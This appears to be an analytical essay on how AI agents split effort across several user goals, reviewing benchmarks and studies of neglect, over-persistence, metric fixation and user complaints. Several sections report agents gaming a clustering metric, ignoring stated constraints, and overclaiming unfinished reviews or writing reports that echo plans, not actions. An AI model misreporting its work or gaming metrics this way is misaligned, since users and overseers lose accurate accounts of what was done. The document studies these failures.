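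Every problem is worth one point, so the test measures efficiency, not fairness to a user's goals. Without tools, hard problems made up a smaller share of the reference's choices than of the contest, which makes sense when a hard problem earns no more than an easy one. In the running example, though, the job search could be the hardest of the three goals and still deserve three of the four hours.

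### Staying too long and stopping too soon

The clearest case of neglect comes from DeepSeek-Chat, which Wang and colleagues tested in addition to the six main models. It had ten actions for a coding contest with six problems and started with the third. It used five actions to write and rewrite a program and three more to fix it. The ninth action produced a version that compiled, and the tenth tested it. The program was wrong, and the agent hadn't tried the other five problems, so it scored 0 of 6. In solo runs, the same model had solved four of those five with two actions each, so the reference plan earned four points with eight actions.

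The third problem was easy, and the model had solved it alone with three actions. After each error, the agent looked for the next repair without checking whether its next two actions would achieve more on another problem.

Ten annotators read all 18,000 contest runs and recorded why models missed problems in the reference selection. With tools and a 20% budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was that they had used the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% to 95% of their misses. At the 80% budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67%. In these cases, a model began a problem it could solve alone and then left it without submitting an answer.

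Agents therefore failed mostly by concentrating on the wrong things when the budget was tight, and by leaving work unfinished when it was looser. The unfinished work resembles the tuning experiment, where an even split gave every component too few trials to be useful, but a shortage of budget doesn't explain all of it. In one puzzle contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro noted that its palindrome lacked some required letters. It still had an action left after trying all six problems, but it submitted the faulty palindrome anyway.

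The order of the problems also affected how much effort models put into each one. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the problems were in random order. At the 20% budget, models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would have been 17%. A user who mentions the holiday first might therefore get thorough research on it but only a thin list of vacancies.

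### Requiring one attempt at everything

Wang and colleagues tried a simple remedy on three of the models, with tools and a 20% budget. An agent had to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. In coding, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 problems, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92, and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. Results in the other two domains were mixed, and Hy-3's average on the puzzles fell from 1.22 to 0.48.

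One pair of runs shows how the gain in coding can come from spreading actions over more problems. With seven actions and no rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent three on each of the first two problems and one on the last, and solved two. Under a version of the rule that also limited repeated checking, it spent two actions on the first problem and one on each of the others, and solved four.

Wang and colleagues think the rule helped in coding because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work on it is worthwhile. The number of actions allowed may matter as much. These models had seven or eight actions in a coding contest, enough to try all six problems, but only two or three in the other domains. When there are too few actions to try every problem, the rule only forbids second attempts. An assistant with four hours can easily spend ten minutes on each of three goals, so its situation is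 closer to the coding contests.

### Investing before the evidence is in

Some work on a goal is an investment, such as writing a program to check letting sites every morning. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents wait for evidence before they invest. An agent sees 60 tasks one at a time, drawn from eight types, and can build only three tools. A tool earns a point for the current task and for every later task of the same type. Three types are common, with about 17 tasks each, and five are rare, with about two each. The agent doesn't know which types are common, and the researchers made sure at least one of the first three tasks was rare.

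It is usually best to wait until a type comes up again before building a tool for it. Waiting loses one point, while building a tool for a rare type can lose about fifteen. An agent that builds tools for the first three types it sees, one of which turns out to be rare, will collect about 36 of a possible 51 points.

Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences in four forms. In the simplest, the tasks were coloured balls that the agent could keep or pass. The second used real mathematics problems, but the agent still only had to choose whether to keep or pass each one. In the third, the agent had to write code to keep a problem, although faulty code earned the same points. In the fourth, it had to build a working script. The table gives the percentage of investments that each model made the first time it saw a type.

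| Model | Balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Working script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

All four models waited for evidence in the first two forms, which shows that they could follow the strategy, but most stopped as soon as they had to write code. In the ball game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it was "still gathering information", but in the script version it started writing a script for the first problem it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol still partly held back when its code didn't have to work, but not when it did.

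Wang and Xu trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the ball game until its rate of investing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The skill carried over when they replaced the balls with coins or arrows, but the model got no better at deciding when to write a script. A user who asks an assistant how it would divide four hours may therefore get a sensible plan that is a poor guide to what the assistant will do once it starts work.

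### Stopping in time

An agent can also neglect one goal because it misjudges how close it is to finishing another. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working without a budget on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that need several searches, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given turn and asked the same model to estimate how much more it would need, or to declare the task impossible.

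On every kind of task, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that would fail, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly predicted failure only in the last fifth. Performance on the tasks correlated only weakly with accuracy on these predictions (about 0.35).

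Stopping when a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how else the tokens could be used. Suppose 100 tasks use equal numbers of tokens and 60 succeed. If early stopping saves 40% of the tokens on the failures but loses three successes, the 100 tasks use 84% of the original budget. Spending the rest on similar tasks brings the total to about 68 successes. An assistant with several goals can use the saved tokens on its other goals, while an agent with only one task just loses some chance of finishing it.

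Agents may also continue after they have succeeded. In the *SimulCost* (2026) benchmark, models choose settings for physics simulations. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the best one, although they had been told that every attempt added to the total computation. Other models stopped as soon as a simulation converged and missed signs that a setting requiring less computation would have worked. A fixed instruction to stop sooner would help the first group but make the second worse.

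### Metric fixation in automated research

An agent can neglect an objective that its score doesn't measure. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes twelve weeks in which AI agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. In one of the two systems, the agent had to group books into clusters and was scored mainly on how similar the books in each cluster were. The agent found it could raise this score by making more and smaller clusters. At the deeper levels, the clusters shrank to single books, which made the grouping useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation.

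They responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of cluster size. Even so, in 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the trade-off was structural. If no grouping could meet all three targets, the agent's failure is weak evidence of how well it balanced its effort, and it needed a person to decide which target to relax. The company's other system used a single score and had no comparable problem.

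Both systems also had trouble leaving an unproductive line of work. The agent in the clustering system tried one kind of extra training signal in ten consecutive experiments, with almost no gain. The other system's team added a second agent that proposed a new direction when the best score had hardly improved over five rounds. An assistant could similarly review all of a user's goals whenever its last few steps on one of them have added little.

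### Two objectives over a hundred steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026), a set of small simulations first published in 2025, provides the most direct evidence that a language model can drop a goal. It tested two models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current figures, its rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers.

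In one task, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goals, whose totals started at 110 and 120. Each goal's reward rose with the logarithm of its total. The model lost half a point for each unit beyond the first by which either total differed from the average of the two. It saw the separate rewards and the penalty but no overall score.

Suppose both totals have reached 300. Putting ten units into one goal earns 3.30 and incurs a penalty of 4, while putting five into each earns 3.32 and no penalty. The penalty grows by 5 with each further step on the same goal, and this growth was visible to the model. The logarithm alone gives almost no reason to balance from one step to the next, but the penalty makes concentrating a clear mistake.

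Both models still often settled on one goal and ignored the other completely, in many cases after a balanced start. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved the results considerably, but in some trials the models later switched to pursuing only one goal despite the hint.

In another task, the models had to keep two levels near their targets while random changes pushed the levels up and down. Here too, they often drove one level far past its target, and sometimes they stopped correcting the other. This neglect can't have been a way of saving effort, since they could add to either level without taking anything from the other. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one level to control.

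In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta read the logs one by one because the model ended up pursuing only the first goal in some trials and only the second in others. An average over those trials can look balanced even though no single trial was. But the findings depend on the researchers' reading of a few dozen logs, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models. The paper therefore shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is among current assistants.

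### Why agents fixate

#### Training rewards

One explanation from Pihlakas and colleagues is that developers train models on linear sums of rewards, where maximising a single objective is often good enough. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that agent training mostly rewards correct final answers and neglects other aims, such as using tools efficiently.

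The timing of the failures counts against this explanation. A model that had learned to maximise one objective should do so from the first step, but the models in *BioBlue* often balanced the goals for tens of steps before failing. The explanation also doesn't easily account for Wang and Xu's results, in which the same models divided their budget well in one form of a task and badly in another. A linear reward might still influence what a model falls back on after something else goes wrong. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on a linear reward and one on a concave reward, and running both on long tasks. The experiment with the Inada transformation compared such rewards, but it measured the quality of single responses.

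#### Copying its own past actions

Language models continue patterns in text, and in a long task much of the text is a record of the model's own actions. A model that has put ten units into the first goal several times in a row may do so again because of the pattern. This fits the late onset of the failures, the pointless oscillations in the logs, and how rarely a model recovered once it had collapsed. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract offers only this hypothesis.

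Copying doesn't explain how the pattern starts, because a model that has divided its units evenly for thirty steps has an even pattern to copy. A chance run of corrections to one level could start the collapse, but such runs also occur with a single level, where the models did well. The same abstract doesn't explain why the collapse happens only with several objectives.

Repetition can have other causes. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes action loops, a recurring failure in which an agent keeps choosing from a few actions that don't advance its task. It often attributes them to a poor understanding of how the environment will respond. For example, an agent might repeat a search because it expects a better result, without copying anything.

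#### Losing track of the overall goal

The length of the text probably did not make the agents in the *BioBlue* trials forget their other goals, because it was far from filling the models' context window, which is the amount of text they can process at once. In a related test, Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems of a contest but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Success was on average only 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw the problem alone, and the largest drop was 8.3 points, for Qwen3.7-Max on coding with tools. So the presence of other problems explains little of the trouble models have in dividing a budget among them.

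An agent can fail to use information that is still in its text. The Amazon agent retried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions stated that this didn't work and shouldn't be tested again. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a related failure called goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal replaces the main one. In their example, an agent's first search about a film identified the actress it needed, but the agent ran three more searches on the same film before moving on.

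Shen and colleagues added a second model that watches an agent and intervenes when it drifts. The second model raised performance by 6.7 points on seven sets of search questions, with about one intervention per task. Without special training, it raised performance by only 1.8 points. Reminders can therefore help, but deciding when to give them and what they should contain takes some skill.

#### Poor estimates

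An agent that overestimates its chances has a reason to keep working on the same problem. If it estimates an 80% chance that its next action will finish the problem, the rule of equal marginal value favors continuing, and the agent will overestimate again after the next failure. This explanation fits the optimism that Lin and colleagues measured and the ten actions that DeepSeek-Chat used on one program. It fits *BioBlue* less well, because the models could see the size of the penalty and didn't have to estimate it.

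*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) supports a similar view for models that choose which experiments to run. The models explored too little, which the study attributes to a lack of competence rather than a preference for familiar options. They also overreacted to weak signals, and a tool that supplied explicit uncertainty estimates only partly corrected this. An assistant might likewise need help using estimates as well as making them.

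On present evidence, poor estimates best explain the failures under a shared budget, and copying is the most plausible explanation for the collapse in *BioBlue*. Pihlakas and colleagues also suggest that long repetition may shift a model's internal activity towards more erratic behaviour, but they didn't measure this.

The copying hypothesis would be easy to test. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that a model could do well in their tasks without seeing the history, so a researcher could rerun the same trials showing only the current totals, rewards and penalties. If the models then stayed balanced, developers could try giving an assistant a short, current summary of each goal instead of a long log of its past actions.

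## What complaints about neglected goals show

Users often notice a neglected goal only when they look at the results. In the running example, the assistant spends three hours on the job search and one on the flat search, and the user writes, "You did nothing about the holiday." The complaint is accurate, but what the assistant should change depends on what the user means.

The user may mean that the holiday matters more than the assistant assumed. They may want the holiday to get at least a minimum share, however little it matters. They may accept the split but object that nobody told them about it. Or they may have changed their mind since the morning.

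What users write often doesn't show why they are dissatisfied. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations between users and language models, along with the users' notes on how they went. In 11 of the 45 that failed, the user was dissatisfied, but neither the conversation nor the notes showed why.

### Wrong weights or a missing floor

Under the original split, the job and the flat both have a marginal value of 1.5 per hour. So if the user is right that the holiday should have received some time, its weight must be above 1.5.

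Suppose the weight is 2. By the rule of equal marginal value, the new split is 2.82 hours for the job, 0.91 for the flat and 0.27 for the holiday. Doubling the holiday's weight has gained it only 16 minutes. With a weight of w, the holiday gets

$\frac{7w}{9+w} - 1$

hours, so it needs a weight of about 2.45 to get half an hour and 3.6, more than the flat search, to get a full hour.

The correction also adds very little value. If the holiday has a weight of 2, the new split has a total value of 10.46 and the old one 10.40. Few people would complain about a loss of 0.06, or 0.6%. If the holiday matters as much as the flat, with a weight of 3, the loss is 0.48, which someone might well notice. An assistant that picks the smallest weight consistent with the complaint is therefore probably underreacting, or has misunderstood what the user wants.

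A user who wanted a floor will complain again. If a workable itinerary takes half an hour, 16 minutes of work produces only part of one. If the assistant responds by raising the weight to 3, the holiday gets 45 minutes, and the user may be satisfied for now. But in a ten-hour session the same weight would give the holiday 2 hours 15 minutes, when the user only wanted half an hour.

The two readings are easier to tell apart when the budget changes:

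| Budget | Holiday time with a weight of 2 | Holiday time with a weight of 1 and a half-hour floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 0 | 30 min |
| 4 h | 16 min | 30 min |
| 10 h | 1 h 22 min | 30 min |

The assistant can therefore ask, "If I had only two hours, would you still want some of it spent on the holiday?" A user whose weight is 2 should say no, and a user who wants a floor should say yes. Someone with a weight above 2.25 would also say yes, so the assistant may need to add, "And if I had ten hours, would you want more than half an hour spent on it?" A user who wants only a floor will say no.

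If the user doesn't reply, half an hour is the safer guess. If the weight turns out to be 2, spending half an hour on the holiday gives a total of 10.43, which is 0.04 below the best possible and still better than the original split. But if the user wanted an itinerary, spending 16 minutes may produce nothing they can use.

### Not being told, and changing one's mind

The assistant can also ask, "If I had told you at the start that the holiday would get no time, would you have changed the plan?" A user who answers "No, but I'd have booked it myself" accepts how the assistant divided its time, so giving the holiday more weight would make the next plan worse for them. They lost the chance to book the holiday themselves, and the cheap fares may be gone by the time they complain.

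A change of mind is a different case. Suppose the holiday's weight was 1 in the morning and is 2 now, because a friend has offered to come along. The four hours were well spent. If the user adds a fifth, the best plan puts 27 minutes of it into the holiday, 22 into the job and 11 into the flat, just as if the weight had been 2 all along. But the assistant should draw a different lesson for later requests, because if it treats the change as correcting an earlier mistake, it may give holidays too much weight next time.

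For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. They classed the user as a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. This suggests that a change of mind seldom explains a complaint about a neglected goal, although the share could be higher among complaints than among sessions.

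### What studies of complaints have counted

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of complaints about coding agents, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories. The researchers counted an episode as misalignment only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model read each session and recorded such episodes with supporting quotations. A second pass rejected records that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine.

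In 38% of the episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. One episode could have several labels.

Tang and colleagues also found that, in the 9% of episodes with a resolution visible in the log, 91% of resolutions came only after the developer pushed back. This is largely a result of the method. An episode entered the data only if the developer objected, so mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed by itself would mostly be missing. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves.

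The study has no separate category for parts of a request that the agent omitted or left unfinished. Such an omission could count as a violated constraint, a misreading or, if the agent said it had finished, a false report. The second pass also tended to remove omissions. It rejected claims that the agent hadn't done something if the work might have happened outside the chat log, and claims about sessions that ended before the agent could finish. These two kinds of claim made up 49% of all rejections. Rejecting them was reasonable, because a chat log can't prove that nothing happened, but it probably removed some real omissions.

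*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,623 failures that people had described on Reddit into 23 categories. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for misbehaviour in 42,920 coding-agent sessions at Meta, whether or not anyone had complained.

| Study | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Stopping before the task is complete | 4.5% of reported failures |
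| Mittal and colleagues | A poor plan, such as one that omits objectives or is needlessly complex | 1.8% of reported failures |
| Mittal and colleagues | Departing from the expected procedure, for instance by skipping steps | 11.5% of reported failures |
| Nanda and colleagues | Not following instructions, which includes omitting key details | 16% of sessions |

None of these studies reports the share of complaints that concern neglected goals. The nearest figure is the 4.5% for stopping early, and it can't be read as a rate. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, their answers barely correlated (0.03) with how often each failure came up on Reddit. All three studies are mostly or entirely about coding, where the goals usually come from a single project. Someone looking for a job while planning a holiday may complain about different things.

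### Why complaints are a biased signal

#### Users who say nothing

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Much of this is because most of the conversations ended after one message, so the user sent no later message that could have contained an objection. The figure was 50% among longer conversations, which is a better guide for an assistant that a user talks to all day.

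Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. No user saw the new answers, so this comparison is weak evidence of how often today's users stay silent.

People also forget failures they have experienced. When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a failure without help, only half described a specific one. Nobody mentioned an agent being too flattering, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this failure said they had experienced it. An assistant may therefore learn less from a general question, such as "Is everything all right?", than from a specific one, such as "Did you expect me to have started on the holiday?"

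#### Neglect that shows late

A user will notice a stalled job search within a week or two, but may take until July to notice that they haven't planned a holiday, and decades to notice that they haven't sorted out their pension. If the assistant waits for complaints before adjusting how much weight it gives each goal, it will keep moving time towards the goals whose neglect shows quickly.

Finding a problem late can also make it harder to fix. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on sequences of requests that built on one another. An agent was far more likely to fail a request if an earlier mistake was still in place, but work repaired in time was as reliable as work that had never been wrong. Mistaken complaints did little damage by comparison. Rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points, although rejecting half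 of the correct work cancelled most of the benefit of checking. A user who suspects that the assistant has dropped a goal therefore has good reason to ask early, even if such suspicions are often wrong.

#### Loud goals and quiet ones

Suppose the user looks at the list of flats every evening and complains about it three times, but never thinks about the holiday. If the assistant adds 1 to the flat's weight after each complaint, the weight rises from 3 to 6, and the job and the flat get two hours each. By the user's true weights, the total falls from 10.40 to 9.89. The holiday is also further from getting any time, because it now needs a weight above 2 instead of 1.5. So a complaint about one goal takes time from the others, and the user may never complain about their neglect.

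An assistant could reduce this problem by responding to the content of a complaint and ignoring how often the user repeats it. Three messages about the same short list of flats are hardly three independent pieces of evidence about how much the flat matters to the user.

#### Learning to hide neglect

If a developer trains an assistant to receive fewer complaints, the assistant can learn to neglect users' goals less or to make the neglect harder to see, and hiding neglect usually takes much less effort than correcting it.

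Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents hide unfinished work. They gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened. Although reading a single distinctive line counted as covering a file, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

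The files belonged to one request, so this isn't a direct test of dropped goals. The researchers also designed the tasks to demand unusual thoroughness, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. Each task contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew there was more to check.

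Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task, because a report that admits a gap can get a lower rating than one that claims to be complete. They didn't test this, but OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI said it reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete runs.

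The trend in complaints fits this worry but doesn't confirm it. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of what remained. That share could have grown just because other problems shrank faster. The growth also wasn't statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately.

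### Does a neglected goal have a claim of its own?

Someone might say that the holiday was owed some time, whatever the user would have gained from it. The philosophers Larry Temkin and T. M. Scanlon have built accounts of fairness on the complaints people can make, and applying their accounts to goals can test this idea.

In *Inequality* (1993), Temkin holds that people have a complaint if they are worse off than others through no fault of their own. He considers measuring the size of the complaint against the average, the best-off person, or everyone who is better off. In the original split, the job reaches a value of 8.32, the flat 2.08 and the holiday 0. The complaint about the holiday is then 3.47 measured against the average, 8.32 against the job, or 10.40 against the job and the flat combined. On every measure, it is the largest complaint about any of the three goals.

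All these complaints vanish if each goal reaches 1.42, as under leximin, but they also vanish if the assistant does no work at all. Temkin accepts the corresponding result for people, that bringing everyone down to the same level makes things better in one respect, though perhaps much worse overall. That view is controversial even for people, but it at least rests on the unfairness of one person having less than another. It isn't unfair to anyone that a user's job search is worth more to them than their holiday planning.

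Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and Scanlon compares their objections one at a time, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one. In the best-known example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful shocks in a television station, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones however many people are watching.

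Treating each goal as if it could object doesn't clearly help the holiday. A half-hour floor would raise the holiday's value by 0.41 but lower the job search's by 0.52 and the flat's by 0.26, so the job search would have the largest single objection. The holiday's objection could outweigh it only if it counted for more because the holiday is the worst served, which is what a defender of the neglected goal was trying to establish.

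As with leximin, the more basic problem is that the reasons Scanlon compares belong to people. Unless the plan affects someone else, such as a partner who expects to go on the holiday, the only complaint to consider is the user's.

Scanlon's account does support a user who objects to not being told that a goal would be neglected. In discussing promises, Scanlon argues that someone who leads another person to expect an action must take reasonable steps to prevent a significant loss if they don't follow through. A timely warning can be enough. An assistant that accepts three goals without comment leads the user to expect work on all three. Even if a program can't owe anyone anything, its developer can be responsible for making sure it gives the warning. Without one, the user may have a fair complaint even if the assistant divided its effort in the best possible way.

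### Announcing, reporting and asking

An assistant can tell the user how it plans to split its time before it starts, report afterwards what it left undone, or ask the user what they want. If the user wanted a minimum for any goal, hearing the plan first lets them say so while all four hours are still available. By the time of a final report those hours have been used, but the user can still add half an hour or plan the holiday themselves.

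Announcements are useful only if the assistant keeps to them or says when it doesn't. One reason to doubt that it will is that some coding models planned their investments well in a ball game but not when they had to write scripts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, actions and final reports in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. The further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A user who had read "half an hour on the holiday" in the morning might therefore read something similar in the evening, whatever the assistant had done.

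The reports also mentioned only about one action in eleven. That isn't a fault by itself, since users don't want a list of every file an agent opened. But it means a user can't tell whether the assistant worked on a goal that the report doesn't mention, so the report has to state which goals the assistant didn't work on.

Telling an agent to describe its coverage may not be enough. Smyth and colleagues' instructions already asked agents to say how they had scoped their reviews, and most agents with gaps still hid them. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a stricter format while a search was still pending. The model had to add a structured record that either listed the open items or declared that there were none. The record mirrored the prose, so a form with a space for unfinished work isn't a reliable check on a misleading answer. The paper also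 cites earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues in which the instruction "Be honest in your response" substantially increased disclosure in most of eight scenarios. Developers should probably use that instruction anyway, since it is easy to add.

A sounder approach is to take part of the report from a record the model doesn't write. The software around an assistant already logs its actions, and could add up the time spent on each goal. Some actions would be hard to assign to a single goal, such as a search for flats near a possible employer, but a goal with no actions at all would be easy to spot.

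The model would still have to explain what the work achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report state what the agent's actions established and what still needs checking. In one of its cases, an agent tested part of a plugin with a simulated client and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. For the holiday, "I compared fares for two dates but haven't looked at hotels" is more useful than "holiday planning is under way".

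Of these remedies, only asking can show why a user is unhappy, but agents seldom ask. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Some of that pushback would have happened even if Claude Code had asked more often, because people often discover what they want only when they see a result. Questions also take the user's time, whereas an announcement does so only if the user disagrees with it.

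An assistant can announce its plan and ask a question in the same message: "I plan to spend three hours on the job search and one on the flat, which leaves nothing for the holiday. I could give the holiday half an hour by taking twenty minutes from the job search and ten from the flat. Would you like that?" If the user doesn't answer, the assistant can start on the job search, which comes first under either plan, and leave the choice open until the last half hour.
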